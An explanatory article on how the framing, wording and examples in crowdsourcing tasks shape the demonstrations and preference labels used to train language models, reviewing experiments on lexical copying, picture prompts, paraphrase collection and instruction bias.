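# How task framing and wording affect the demonstrations and preference labels that crowd workers produce for AI training

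## What crowd workers produce for AI training, and what a task shows them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to continue a passage plausibly by training on very large collections of text. Answering a question well is a different skill, and to teach it, developers pay people for two more kinds of data. A demonstration is an example, written by a person, of what the model should produce. A preference label is a person's judgement of which of two or more outputs is better. Many of these workers are crowd workers, hired through an online platform or a vendor for short writing or judging tasks. Research papers also call them annotators or labellers.

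Workers read each task as text on a screen. Survey researchers have found over several decades that the wording and order of questions can change people's answers, as Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) note in *Annotation Sensitivity*. If the same is true of training data, part of what a model learns comes from how the task's designer worded it.

### From the worker's screen into the model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually full public account of the process, describing how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. It chose them with a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

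To produce a demonstration, a worker reads a prompt, such as "Write a story about a wise frog", works out what the user probably wanted, and writes the story. If the request is too unclear, the worker skips it. The prompt and story then join a dataset of about 13,000 training examples. Workers also wrote most of the prompts, because users of GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model, seldom phrased their requests as instructions. The researchers built several training examples from a single worker-written instruction, so one person's phrasing could enter the data more than once.

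The next step is fine-tuning, which further trains an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This makes the model more likely to produce each word of the worker's story, given the prompt and the words before it. The model therefore picks up the story's vocabulary, length and tone along with its content. The InstructGPT demonstrations for worker-written prompts had a median length of only 18 tokens (words or pieces of words).

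*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates a preference label with an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of several language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source, and the person judging prefers this second answer. OpenAI had workers judge between four and nine outputs for each prompt. They rated each output from 1 to 7, answered a set of yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranked all the outputs from best to worst. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four outputs give six pairs and nine give 36.

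These pairs go into a reward model, a model trained on preference labels to give each output a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = logistic(r(a) − r(b)), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two outputs. Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and logistic(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that 82 workers in 100 would prefer the Ramaphosa answer. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, since only the difference counts. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. A choice of the Zuma answer would reduce the difference about four and a half times as strongly as a choice of the Ramaphosa answer would increase it, because the model gave the Zuma answer only an 18% chance of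 being chosen. If a rephrased question lowered the share of workers preferring the Ramaphosa answer from 82% to 70%, the best-fitting difference would shrink from 1.5 to about 0.85.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model answers prompts, such a reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, so the scores replaced workers' judgments on outputs that no worker had seen. Newer methods such as direct preference optimization don't use a separate reward model, as Liu and colleagues explain, but they still start from preference pairs.

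### Who does this work in 2026

The workforce has changed since InstructGPT. Anthropic's 2022 work used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and later from Upwork. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect such data, reports that Anthropic has named "data work platforms" as intermediaries for its more recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that crowd workers still do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and that the training data also include text generated by other models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists data from vendors and "experienced professionals", as well as synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI does not state how much came from each.

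Hired experts now make up a large part of the workforce. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that the start-up Mercor, whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, took on more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, and that a dermatologist could earn up to $250 an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes coders, lawyers and journalists who write prompts, evaluate a model's reasoning and grade its outputs on several such platforms.

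The tasks have also grown. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature from 凤凰网, follows a worker on a Mercor project where several hundred people wrote sample user questions, then ideal answers, then detailed criteria for an ideal answer. Each task took hours. Nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for. This is one person's account, but it shows how a single briefing can shape both a demonstration and the standard for grading later answers.

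Models have taken over much of the simpler labelling, and *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) argues for reserving scarce expert effort for difficult cases. Crowd workers also use models without being asked to. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers that they took to be model-written. The true share of studies affected may be higher, since some researchers may not have looked and detection is unreliable. In any recent writing experiment, some workers may have pasted the task into a chatbot, so an apparent effect of the task's wording on people may partly be an effect on models.

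Human reactions to wording still matter under these arrangements. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, grant that preference data may lose importance as models train more on problems with checkable answers, but consider human judgement still central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. They also point out that even sophisticated people may lack a stable opinion on a question they have not considered. Expertise in dermatology, for example, may not protect someone from being influenced by the phrasing of a question about tone. It is much less clear how far findings from crowd workers apply to such experts.

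### The parts of a task

A worker's answer can respond to anything on the screen. The instructions that OpenAI wrote for the final evaluations of InstructGPT, together with its rating screens, contain every part that later experiments have varied:

- The instructions proper, which define terms and set priorities. OpenAI explained "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" at length and placed the last two above the first for most tasks.
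- Worked examples. A good output should not assume that "football" means American football. It may invent a context for an email to Socrates, but not for a reply to an email that the user has supplied.
- The item, meaning the prompt to answer or the outputs to compare, with whatever words they happen to contain.
- The scenario or stated purpose. In borderline cases workers were to imagine a customer assistant trying to help them, and to ask which output they would rather receive.
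- The question. OpenAI at one time asked whether an output was "potentially harmful". It dropped this because workers had to speculate too much about how people would use the text, and asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class.
- The response format: a seven-point scale, a yes-or-no box, or a ranking that allowed ties.
- The order of presentation. Workers answered questions about violence, sexual content and bad advice before they ranked the outputs, so those concerns could be fresh in their minds when the ranking began.

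The parts overlap in practice. For example, one of the yes-or-no questions was whether an output was inappropriate for a customer assistant, so the question itself included the scenario.

### Priming, lexical copying and framing

Priming is the influence of what a worker has just seen on what the worker then writes or chooses. Lexical copying is the reuse, in a worker's text, of words or phrases from the task's prompt or examples. Researchers can count copying, but they can only infer priming, because it is a cause. Priming may lead to copying, but so may a wish to finish quickly, and often the prompt's word is the right one. A story about a wise frog, for example, will contain the word "frog". Priming can also act without copying, for example if a question about violence leads a worker to rank a violent story lower a minute later.

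A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by wording the same content or question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the standard example of a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", which carry identical information but lead people to different choices. Establishing a framing effect requires at least two versions and a good argument that they mean the same thing. That argument can be harder to make than it looks. Kern and colleagues mention that people answer differently when asked whether government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Forbidding something is logically the same as not allowing it, but respondents may well hear "forbid" as harsher.

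When researchers ask workers to prioritize a different quality, the labels should change. While collecting InstructGPT's training data, Ouyang and colleagues told workers to prioritize helpfulness to the user; in the final evaluations, they told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness. A worker who ranks a useful but slightly inaccurate answer first under the earlier instruction and lower under the later one has followed instructions both times.

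Careless clicks produce random error. Ghafouri and colleagues report that one person in the PRISM data scored the same response 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another, although the model had merely repeated the user's prompt. The person probably did not read the response before giving it 47. Such errors scatter in both directions, so their average shrinks as more workers label the same item. Adding workers does not shrink a framing effect in this way, because everyone who reads the word "mortality" is pushed in the same direction. Careful workers also form some judgements only while answering, from whatever considerations are salient at the time. Psychologists call these constructed preferences, and they are probably one way that wording affects the data.

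### Why random assignment gives the cleanest test

Kern and colleagues tested whether the layout of a task changes how people label hate speech and offensive language in tweets. They recruited 917 workers on the platform Prolific in late 2022 and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of the task. Every version used the same 3,000 tweets, definitions and tutorial examples. The versions differed in whether the two kinds of label appeared on the same screen and in which kind came first.

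Without random assignment, different versions of a task may attract or keep different kinds of workers. A longer version may keep only the patient ones, and a version posted at the weekend may draw people with weekday jobs. Random assignment prevents workers' traits from determining which version they get, whether the researchers measured those traits, such as age, or never thought of them. The groups can still differ by chance, so Kern and colleagues compared the demographic make-up of their five groups and found no meaningful imbalance. They also used statistical tests to judge whether the differences in results between versions were larger than chance would produce. Each worker labelled up to 50 tweets, and 50 labels from one lenient worker provide much less evidence than 50 labels from 50 workers, so the tests accounted for labels that came from the same worker.

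An experiment that compares versions of a task can explain more when the versions differ less. If two versions present the same two questions on separate screens in opposite orders, any difference in the labels must come from the order. A version with both questions on one screen changes the layout and also reduces the number of screens, so the cause of a difference is less certain. A difference in the labels also doesn't show which version produced better ones.

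Finished datasets don't allow this inference, however large they are. The tweets in this experiment already had labels from an earlier project, in which workers had to treat hate speech and offensive language as mutually exclusive. Kern and colleagues let workers choose both and left the old labels out of their analysis. Comparing the old labels with the new would have mixed the effect of the changed definition with the effects of different workers and a different year. InstructGPT's records have the same problem. Workers prioritized helpfulness in one stage of the project and truthfulness in another, they labeled different outputs in each, and OpenAI kept revising its instructions.

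Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used RLHF preference datasets seldom contain two ratings of the same output by the same person, or equivalent items in varied wordings. Researchers therefore can't use these datasets to estimate the effect of wording. They need new experiments, and those on preference labels for language models remain few and small. Researchers have done much more experimental work on writing tasks and category labels.

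## Lexical copying: how the words of a prompt reappear in workers' writing

Developers of voice assistants hire crowd workers to write many natural phrasings of the same request. Workers first need to know what the request is, and the prompt usually conveys it in words they can reuse. An assistant trained on near-copies of the prompt learns little about how else people might ask.

In *Crowdsourcing the Acquisition of Natural Language Corpora* (2012), Wang, Bohus and colleagues tested whether the form of the prompt makes a difference. Like most of the evidence in this section, their experiment predates chatbots, so people almost certainly wrote the texts.

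### One request as a sentence, a scenario or a list

Three versions of a task presented the same request, for a Chinese restaurant in Seattle, in different forms. The first gave workers a complete sentence: "Find a Seattle restaurant that serves Chinese food." The second gave them a short scenario that began "The goal is to find a restaurant. The city is Seattle" and went on to mention Chinese food. The third listed the goal (find restaurant), the city (Seattle) and the cuisine type (Chinese). In all three, workers had to imagine talking to an automated assistant and write one sentence, in their own words, that contained all the information.

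The experiment covered nine types of request, such as finding a job, scheduling a meeting and asking about traffic. Most types allowed up to three details. The researchers prepared prompts for every selection of details in every order, for a total of 104 combinations. Three of the researchers each worded every combination in all three forms, making 936 prompts, and ten different workers answered each prompt. The 68 workers completed 9,360 tasks on a Microsoft crowdsourcing platform.

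This was a second attempt. In the first, one worker could answer the same prompt many times, and the researchers got many repeated sentences. Workers had also completed the three forms at different times of day, and far fewer had worked on the sentence version. For the second attempt, the researchers posted the work in six batches on weekday mornings and changed the order of the forms each time. This balanced the time of day across the forms, but the researchers did not randomly assign workers to them. Each form attracted between 51 and 53 of the 68 workers, so more than half of the workers must have worked on at least two forms, and they could have reused a phrase from a sentence prompt when answering a list prompt.

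Nobody knew what these workers would have written without any prompt, so the researchers measured copying indirectly. For each request, they took pairs of prompts and calculated how much the two prompts differed and how much the workers' answers to them differed. Very different prompts should produce very different answers if workers copy the wording, but much the same range of sentences if workers ignore it.

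The researchers summarized the result with Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely the ranking of pairs by the difference between their prompts matches the ranking by the difference between their answers. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Form of the prompt | Rank correlation | Average time per task | Clear mistakes by workers |
|---|---|---|---|
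| Sentence | 0.43 | 26.9 seconds | 107 |
| Scenario | 0.23 | 28.5 seconds | 77 |
| List | 0.08 | 25.7 seconds | 59 |

The more sentence prompts differed from each other, the more workers' answers tended to differ, though with many exceptions. This relationship almost disappeared when the prompts were lists. Workers also answered slightly faster with lists and made the fewest mistakes, such as a wrong or missing detail, across roughly 3,100 answers per prompt form. The paper does not name the distance measure used to calculate the correlations or report a significance test for them.

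Wang and colleagues say the ranking of the three forms needs more study, partly because of how they built the prompts. For the sentence form, they wrote a separate sentence for each order of the details. For scenarios and lists, they wrote one fragment per detail and joined the fragments in different orders. Two list prompts by the same person could therefore contain the same words in a different order. With so little variation among the prompts, the correlation could be low even if workers copied a good deal.

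This could explain part of the gap between sentences and the other two forms. It is a weaker explanation for the 0.15 gap between scenarios and lists, because the researchers composed both from fragments. The analysis also pools requests with different numbers of details, and nobody has checked whether this matters.

The correlation also cannot detect copying of words that appear in every prompt. If every prompt contains the word "restaurant" and every worker repeats it, neither the prompts nor the answers differ in that respect. Workers reused the prompt's wording in this way very often, and much of that reuse was correct. After correcting spelling and standardizing formats, the researchers searched the answers automatically and found that 94.5% of them contained every detail just as the prompt had given it.

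Avoiding the prompt's words could even cause errors. For example, some workers shortened "very expensive" to "expensive" without knowing that the system treated these as two different price ranges. The researchers traced 116 errors to such ambiguities in their design.

### Where English overrides the prompt

Workers tended to put details in a preferred order, whichever order the prompt used. They saw a restaurant's price, cuisine and location in all six possible orders, equally often, so copying the order would have made all six about equally common in their answers. Instead, their answers converged on price, cuisine, location, as in "an expensive Italian restaurant in Bellevue". Requests for jobs and films also converged on a preferred order.

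The order of details varied more in requests about bookings and meetings. In these requests, the details tend to follow the noun in separate phrases, and English accepts "for two hours on Friday" about as readily as "on Friday for two hours". Workers still favoured some orders, but none dominated. Wang and colleagues concluded that their prompts did not significantly bias the order of details, and that the answers reflect a natural order where one exists.

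They also tested whether some forms of prompt affect order more than others. They compared the mix of orders that workers wrote after seeing differently ordered prompts, using the Hellinger distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Lists, which seemed to influence vocabulary least, influenced order more than scenarios did when requests had two details. There was no significant difference when requests had three. Lists may influence order because they give workers a sequence to follow, even without supplying a ready-made sentence.

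These results suggest that copying depends partly on how much choice the language leaves. A worker can equally well "book", "reserve" or "make a reservation for" a room, so the verb in the prompt may well influence which one they use. But few people would write "an Italian expensive restaurant", even if the prompt mentioned the cuisine first. A prompt that influenced one feature of a text therefore didn't necessarily influence the others.

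### PINC: counting how much of a text is new

A more direct way to detect copying is to compare each text with its own prompt. Researchers who collect paraphrases often use a score called PINC, short for "Paraphrase In N-gram Changes". An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. PINC takes the n-grams in the new text, finds the share that do not occur in the source, and averages this share over lengths of one to four words:

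PINC = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) / 4

where aₙ is the share of the new text's n-word sequences that are absent from the source. A score of 0 means that the source contains every sequence in the new text, and a score of 1 means that the two have no words in common. Higher scores therefore mean less copying.

In *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017) gave workers prompts that included a question about a university course, "How long has EECS 280 been offered for?" One worker dropped only the last word, writing "How long has EECS 280 been offered?" Every word sequence in the rewrite also occurs in the original, so the rewrite scores 0.

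Another worker wrote "EECS 280 has been in the course listings how many years?" Five of the 11 words in this rewrite ("EECS", "280", "has", "been" and "how") occur in the original. The only two-word sequence it shares with the original is "EECS 280". "Has been" counts as new because the course name separates the two words in the original.

| Length of sequence | Number in the rewrite | Absent from the original | Share absent |
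|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 11 | 6 | 0.545 |
| 2 words | 10 | 9 | 0.900 |
| 3 words | 9 | 9 | 1.000 |
| 4 words | 8 | 8 | 1.000 |

The average of the four shares is 0.861, so the rewrite scores about 0.86.

PINC scores increase with changes in word order as well as vocabulary. One worker rewrote another prompt, "Can I take 280 on Mondays and Wednesdays?", as "On Mondays and Wednesdays, can I take 280?" The rewrite contains no new words but scores about 0.27, because some of its longer word sequences span the point where the two halves now meet, so they don't appear in the prompt.

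The score doesn't account for meaning either. A sentence about the weather would score 1 against the question about EECS 280, so a high PINC indicates good paraphrasing only if someone has also checked that the meaning is intact. PINC also counts unavoidable repetition as copying. A worker who repeats "EECS 280" is counted as copying it, although the course has no other ordinary name.

The same texts can look heavily copied or hardly copied at all, depending on the length of the sequences compared. *Nash Equilibrium Text* (2026) analyzes CLAPNQ, a dataset that pairs questions and passages with reference answers. The passages contain 97.6% of the words and word pieces in those answers, but only 4% of the complete answers appear in the passage as one unbroken stretch. In PubMedQA, a dataset of biomedical questions whose reference answers are the conclusions of research abstracts, only 49.3%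 of the answers' content words occur in the accompanying text.

These figures describe finished datasets, so they can't show what the writers would have produced from a different prompt. Developers may want high overlap in demonstrations that answer questions from a supplied document, because a model that keeps to the document's wording has fewer chances to change its meaning.

### Pictures in place of words

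If the words in a prompt lead to copying, a prompt without words should reduce it. Wang and colleagues suggested using pictures instead, but warned that they might be hard to design and ambiguous. Novikova, Lemon and Rieser (2016) tried picture prompts in *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data*.

They asked workers to describe restaurants and pubs, given between three and eight facts about each. Some workers saw the facts in a compact notation:

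name[Loch Fyne], eatType[restaurant], familyFriendly[yes], priceRange[cheap], food[Japanese]

Others saw icons on a city map, positioned to show where the place was. The researchers prepared 75 sets of facts and kept the two sets of instructions as similar as they could. Automatic checks rejected answers that were too short, lacked a required name or repeated an earlier submission. After exclusions, 744 descriptions from text prompts and 498 from picture prompts remained.

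The descriptions of Loch Fyne show the difference the researchers hoped for. A worker shown the notation wrote "Loch Fyne is a family friendly restaurant serving cheap Japanese food", which keeps the prompt's vocabulary almost unchanged. A worker shown the picture wrote that it served "low cost Japanese style cuisine" and catered for "everyone, including families with small children".

Other crowd workers then rated the descriptions on six-point scales. They judged whether each one gave enough useful information, whether a native speaker could have produced it, and whether they liked its phrasing.

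| Rating | Text prompts | Picture prompts | Average gain | Gain with eight facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 4.28 | 4.51 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Naturalness | 4.09 | 4.43 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Phrasing | 4.01 | 4.40 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

Only the descriptions with eight facts show gains of around 0.5 points, the improvement given in the paper's abstract. The average gains are between about a sixth and a quarter of a standard deviation, so the two sets of ratings overlap heavily. The interaction between prompt type and number of facts was not significant for any of the three ratings, so the statistical tests do not support the abstract's claim that pictures help more as the number of facts grows. For phrasing, the gain was smaller with five facts (0.24) than with three (0.36).

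The design also has weaknesses. Novikova and colleagues posted the text prompts on one working day and the picture prompts on another, instead of assigning workers at random. Thirteen people did both tasks, and the researchers removed their picture descriptions to keep the groups separate. The researchers' tests appear to treat all 1,242 descriptions as independent, although 134 workers wrote them, so the tests probably understate the uncertainty.

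The text condition was also unusual in its format, which used brackets and run-together labels such as "priceRange". Some of the benefit of pictures may have come from sparing workers this notation. Comparing pictures with a plain list or an ordinary sentence would give a better idea of how much the words themselves matter.

The researchers used an automatic measure of similarity in meaning between the facts and the descriptions, rather than a count of copied phrases. Similarity averaged 0.82 for text prompts and 0.62 for pictures. They took the lower figure as a sign of more varied wording, because the measure penalizes synonyms. It gives "cheap" and "cheap" a similarity of 1, but "cheap" and "low price" only 0.36. But a description may also score lower because it leaves out a fact. When there were eight facts, descriptions averaged 122 characters for pictures and 145 for text prompts, which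 would fit either explanation. Informativeness ratings can't show which is right, since the raters judged whether a text was useful, and a text can be useful without including everything its writer saw.

The same group's later work on the E2E dataset, a collection of about 50,000 restaurant descriptions for training text-generating systems, suggests that omission was a real problem. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019) explain in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* that only 20% of the dataset came from pictures, although the conclusion of *The E2E Dataset* (2017) describes the data simply as "crowdsourced using pictorial stimuli". Workers who saw pictures tended to leave things out, especially the fact that a place was a restaurant, which is hard to draw. Making the pictures also took some manual work, which would have been expensive on a large scale.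 The researchers therefore used pictures for only part of the data, to add some variety while limiting errors and cost.

They then checked 50 items from the finished dataset by hand. Thirty descriptions matched the facts, 11 left something out and 9 added something. This is an error rate of 40%, though a sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate. Pictures may account for some of these errors but probably not most, because about four in five descriptions came from text prompts. The researchers had also told workers to include every fact but did not penalize them for skipping one. They collected about eight descriptions for each set of facts to help systems cope with the errors.

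Novikova and colleagues also randomized the order of the facts in the text prompts, because they understood Wang and colleagues to have found that order primes workers. Dušek and colleagues repeat that reading. But Wang and colleagues had concluded nearly the opposite about order, and in their experiment the prompt's wording seemed to matter instead. Randomizing is still a sensible precaution, but Wang and colleagues' paper is weak support for the claim that workers follow the order they see.

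### Questions written with the answer in view

A similar problem arises when workers write questions about a passage. For SQuAD, a widely used set of reading-comprehension questions, workers wrote questions while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answers. A worker can easily turn a sentence from the paragraph into a question by replacing the answer with "who" or "when". *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) attributes an "artificially large lexical overlap" in SQuAD to workers seeing the paragraph as they wrote.

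SQuAD's questions share many words with their passages, although some overlap is unavoidable. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) reports an overlap of 53% for single words and 20% for two-word sequences. The figures for OneStopQA, whose questions require more inference, are 46% and 12%. Questions and passages have similar average lengths in the two datasets, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Any question about a passage will share some of its names and common words, which may be why the relative gap between the datasets is much smaller for single words than for two-word sequences.

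Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *TyDi QA*, designed their data collection so that workers wrote questions without seeing the answers. They showed each worker only the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked for a question that the snippet did not answer and that the worker really wanted answered. The question could be only loosely related to the snippet. In their example, a prompt beginning "Apple is a fruit" might lead someone to ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. The researchers then searched Wikipedia for an article that might contain the answer.

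They then counted the words that each question shared with the 200 characters around its answer. The English questions in TyDi QA shared 0.38 words on average, compared with 0.91 in MLQA, which resembles SQuAD, and 1.52 in XQuAD, which takes its English questions from SQuAD.

TyDi QA's English questions average about 7 words, against about 10 in SQuAD, which explains part of the gap. Per 100 words of question, roughly 5 words overlap in TyDi QA and 15 in XQuAD, so the difference shrinks from fourfold to about threefold. The search step probably raised TyDi QA's overlap and so narrowed the gap, because search engines tend to favour articles that contain the words of the question.

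TyDi QA's workers still reused words from the snippets they were shown. Each of the 100 questions that Clark and colleagues examined shared one or two words with its snippet, usually a name or a word that had caught the worker's interest. This did little harm because the snippet did not contain the answer and the researchers left it out of the finished dataset. Developers who ask workers to invent prompts for a chatbot could similarly show them material that suggests a topic without containing the kind of text the model will have to produce.

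The difference also appears in how well simple word matching finds the answers. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) compares a trained search model with BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with a question. On Natural Questions, whose questions come from people who did not already know the answer, BM25 put a passage containing the answer in its top 20 results for 59.1% of questions, compared with 78.4% for the trained model. The trained model consistently did better than BM25 on all five datasets except SQuAD.

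The paper offers two explanations, both conjectures. One is that SQuAD's writers borrowed words from the passage in front of them. The other is that all of SQuAD's passages come from a little over 500 articles, which may have put the trained model at a disadvantage. TriviaQA, another of the five datasets, gives some support to the copying explanation. Its question writers knew the answers but did not work from a particular passage, and the trained model came out ahead on that dataset. Knowing the answer may therefore matter less than seeing the text that contains it. But the datasets also differ in their writers, topics and methods, and none of the comparisons randomly assigned workers to see or not see a passage.

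Telling workers to use their own words doesn't seem to be enough. Wang and colleagues gave that instruction with all three forms of prompt and still found a correlation of 0.43 for sentences. *SelQA* (2016) describes a question-writing task that gave similar advice, but its designers expected workers to borrow from the passage anyway, so they added a step in which workers paraphrased the questions using different terms. For *MS MARCO* (2016), a second editor reviewed each human-written answer and rewrote it if it overlapped heavily with a source passage, because the overlap suggested that the first editor might have copied.

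Another method makes direct copying impossible. *Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind* (2022) describes how researchers collected reading-comprehension questions in several Indian languages. They machine-translated each passage into English, showed workers only the translation, and asked them to write questions in the passage's original language. Different workers then marked the answers in the original passage. Like the pictures used by Novikova and colleagues, the translations gave workers the content without the words they were likely to copy. Translations can also convey facts that are hard to draw, but they can contain errors, and workers may still carry over English word order or phrasing.

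## Instruction examples: how a few samples shape a whole dataset

Task designers often show workers one or two finished examples before the work begins. Workers can imitate these examples, for instance by opening a question in the same way. Because every worker usually sees the same few examples, imitation could spread one designer's phrasing through thousands of items.

### Simple and ambitious examples

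The paraphrases about the course EECS 280 come from an experiment in which Jiang and colleagues compared 13 versions of a paraphrasing task. They collected 200 paraphrases with each version, 2,600 in all, from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker could do only one version and saw its instructions only after accepting the task, so workers could not pick the version that suited them. Jiang and colleagues do not say whether they assigned versions at random.

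The standard version of the instructions showed two ways to rewrite "Which 400 level courses don't have labs?", such as "Of all the 400 level courses, which ones do not include labs?" Both rewrites changed the sentence's structure as well as its words. In another version, the two examples changed only words. A third version showed one example of new wording and one of new structure, and a fourth showed no examples.

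Two of the researchers then judged every paraphrase, counting it as correct only if it would translate into the same database query as the original. For the correct paraphrases, they also calculated PINC, which measures how much of a text is new, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of the task | Correct | PINC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: both examples change words and structure | 74% | 68 |
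| Both examples change words only | 90% | 55 |
| One example changes words, the other structure | 89% | 58 |
| No examples | 84% | 63 |
| Standard examples, but workers rewrite each other's paraphrases | 68% | 74 |
| Standard examples, with a bonus for novelty | 72% | 69 |
| Standard examples, with no bonus | 78% | 66 |

Examples that changed only words raised correctness by 16 points and lowered PINC by 13. Both differences were significant at the 1% level after a correction for multiple comparisons. The version with one example of each kind produced similar differences, which were also significant at that level.

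Correctness was higher without examples (p = 0.07), which Jiang and colleagues attributed to chance differences between the workers. A few careless people could matter, since 7% of workers wrote a quarter of the incorrect paraphrases. The other versions give a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. Five versions, including the standard one, used the same examples and course questions but differed in the bonus, the number of paraphrases requested or whether workers saw the answer. Their correctness ranged from 72% to 82% and their PINC from 65 to 69. The no-examples version falls just outside these ranges, while the two versions with simpler examples fall well outside them.

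In another version, after workers had paraphrased a sentence, the researchers gave the next workers the paraphrase that differed most from the original, in place of the original. PINC rose to 74, which the researchers report as significant, though some of the rise may come from how they chose the paraphrases. Correctness fell to 68%, but this could easily be chance. With 200 paraphrases per version, a gap of six points or more would appear about one time in five even if both versions were equally accurate. Errors can still accumulate when workers build on each other's paraphrases, so Jiang and colleagues recommend checking paraphrases against the original sentence.

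Changing the bonus had no substantial effect on any measure. Workers earned five cents per paraphrase, and the standard version of the task paid another five cents for any paraphrase that matched another worker's, to encourage care. Other versions paid the bonus for novel paraphrases instead, or paid no bonus. Workers apparently judged what makes a good paraphrase from the examples, even when a different kind would have doubled their pay.

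A designer therefore has to choose between accuracy and variety. The words-only examples produced about 167 correct, distinct paraphrases out of 200, against about 147 with the standard examples. Those 167 stayed closer to the original sentences, so they would give a model less exposure to how people really talk. How much accuracy is lost depends on what the data is for. The researchers rejected "Is EECS 378 easier than EECS 280?" as a paraphrase of "Which is easier out of EECS 378 and EECS 280?" because it asks for a yes or no. The original prompt and a similar one accounted for 22% of all errors. A developer who only needs to know what a student wants might accept the two questions as equivalent.

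### The same patterns in 14 datasets

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for the influence of instruction examples on finished datasets. They obtained the instructions given to crowd workers for 14 English datasets, most of them question sets for training and testing language models. For each set of instructions, they searched the examples by hand for recurring sequences of two or more words, merged similar ones and chose the most frequent as the dominant pattern. They then counted how often this pattern occurred in the data the workers wrote.

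The dominant pattern covered about 73% of the instruction examples and 61% of the collected items. The researchers call this over-representation "instruction bias". In Quoref, a dataset that tests whether a system can work out who or what a phrase refers to, four of the 11 examples asked for a name with a phrase such as "What is the name", as did 57% of the training questions and 60% of the test questions. In MC-TACO, which tests common sense about time, all three instruction examples for questions about the duration of events began with "how long", and about 88% of the questions that workers wrote contained that pattern.

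The two averages are somewhat inflated because they count MC-TACO five times, once for each of its question types. Counting it once lowers the share of instruction examples to about 65% and the share of test items from 62% to about 56%. Some percentages also rest on very few examples. For four of MC-TACO's five question types, "100%" means two examples out of two.

Some patterns are also stronger evidence than others that the examples influenced workers. "What is the name" is a specific request, so its frequency in Quoref needs an explanation. In four other datasets, the dominant pattern was "what" followed by any of 20 auxiliary verbs, such as "is", "did" or "would". Many English questions begin that way whether or not the writer has seen an example. In MultiRC, one of the four, only one instruction example in seven had the pattern, but about 40% of the collected questions did. Parmar and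 colleagues say workers amplified the pattern, but 40% may equally be the ordinary frequency of such questions, which the examples happened to under-represent.

### Did the examples cause the patterns?

Similarity between the examples and the data doesn't prove that workers imitated the examples. Designers may have chosen typical examples of the questions they wanted, and workers may have written such questions because the task called for them. Across the 14 datasets, the pattern's share of the examples and its share of the test items have a correlation of about 0.6, but either imitation or the choice of typical examples would produce a correlation. The passages could also explain the similarity. DROP, a dataset about reasoning with numbers, draws many of its passages from reports on American football, which naturally lead to questions such as "How many field goals did Kris Brown kick".

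Parmar and colleagues call it highly unlikely that the patterns are simply natural to the tasks. They point out that a question about duration could also begin "What is the duration of" or "For how much time", yet "how long" dominates. This argument is weak, because English speakers ordinarily ask "how long". They also note that datasets for similar tasks have different dominant patterns. HotpotQA and QASC both require combining several facts, but HotpotQA questions tend to open with phrases such as "In which" and QASC questions with "What is". This is better evidence, although the two datasets differ in more than their examples.

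The paper's best evidence is a small experiment in which graduate students in language technology wrote five questions for each of two tasks, MC-TACO and Quoref, using the instructions either with or without the examples.

| Task | Pattern | Without examples | With examples | In the published dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO, event duration | "how long" | 38% | 68% | 88% |
| Quoref | "What is the name" | 8% | 32% | 57–60% |

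Examples raised the pattern's share by 30 points in one task and 24 in the other. They also reduced the number of patterns, from ten to four for MC-TACO and from nine to five for Quoref. The students' 38% without examples suggests that "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration, but would have been much less dominant if workers had seen no examples.

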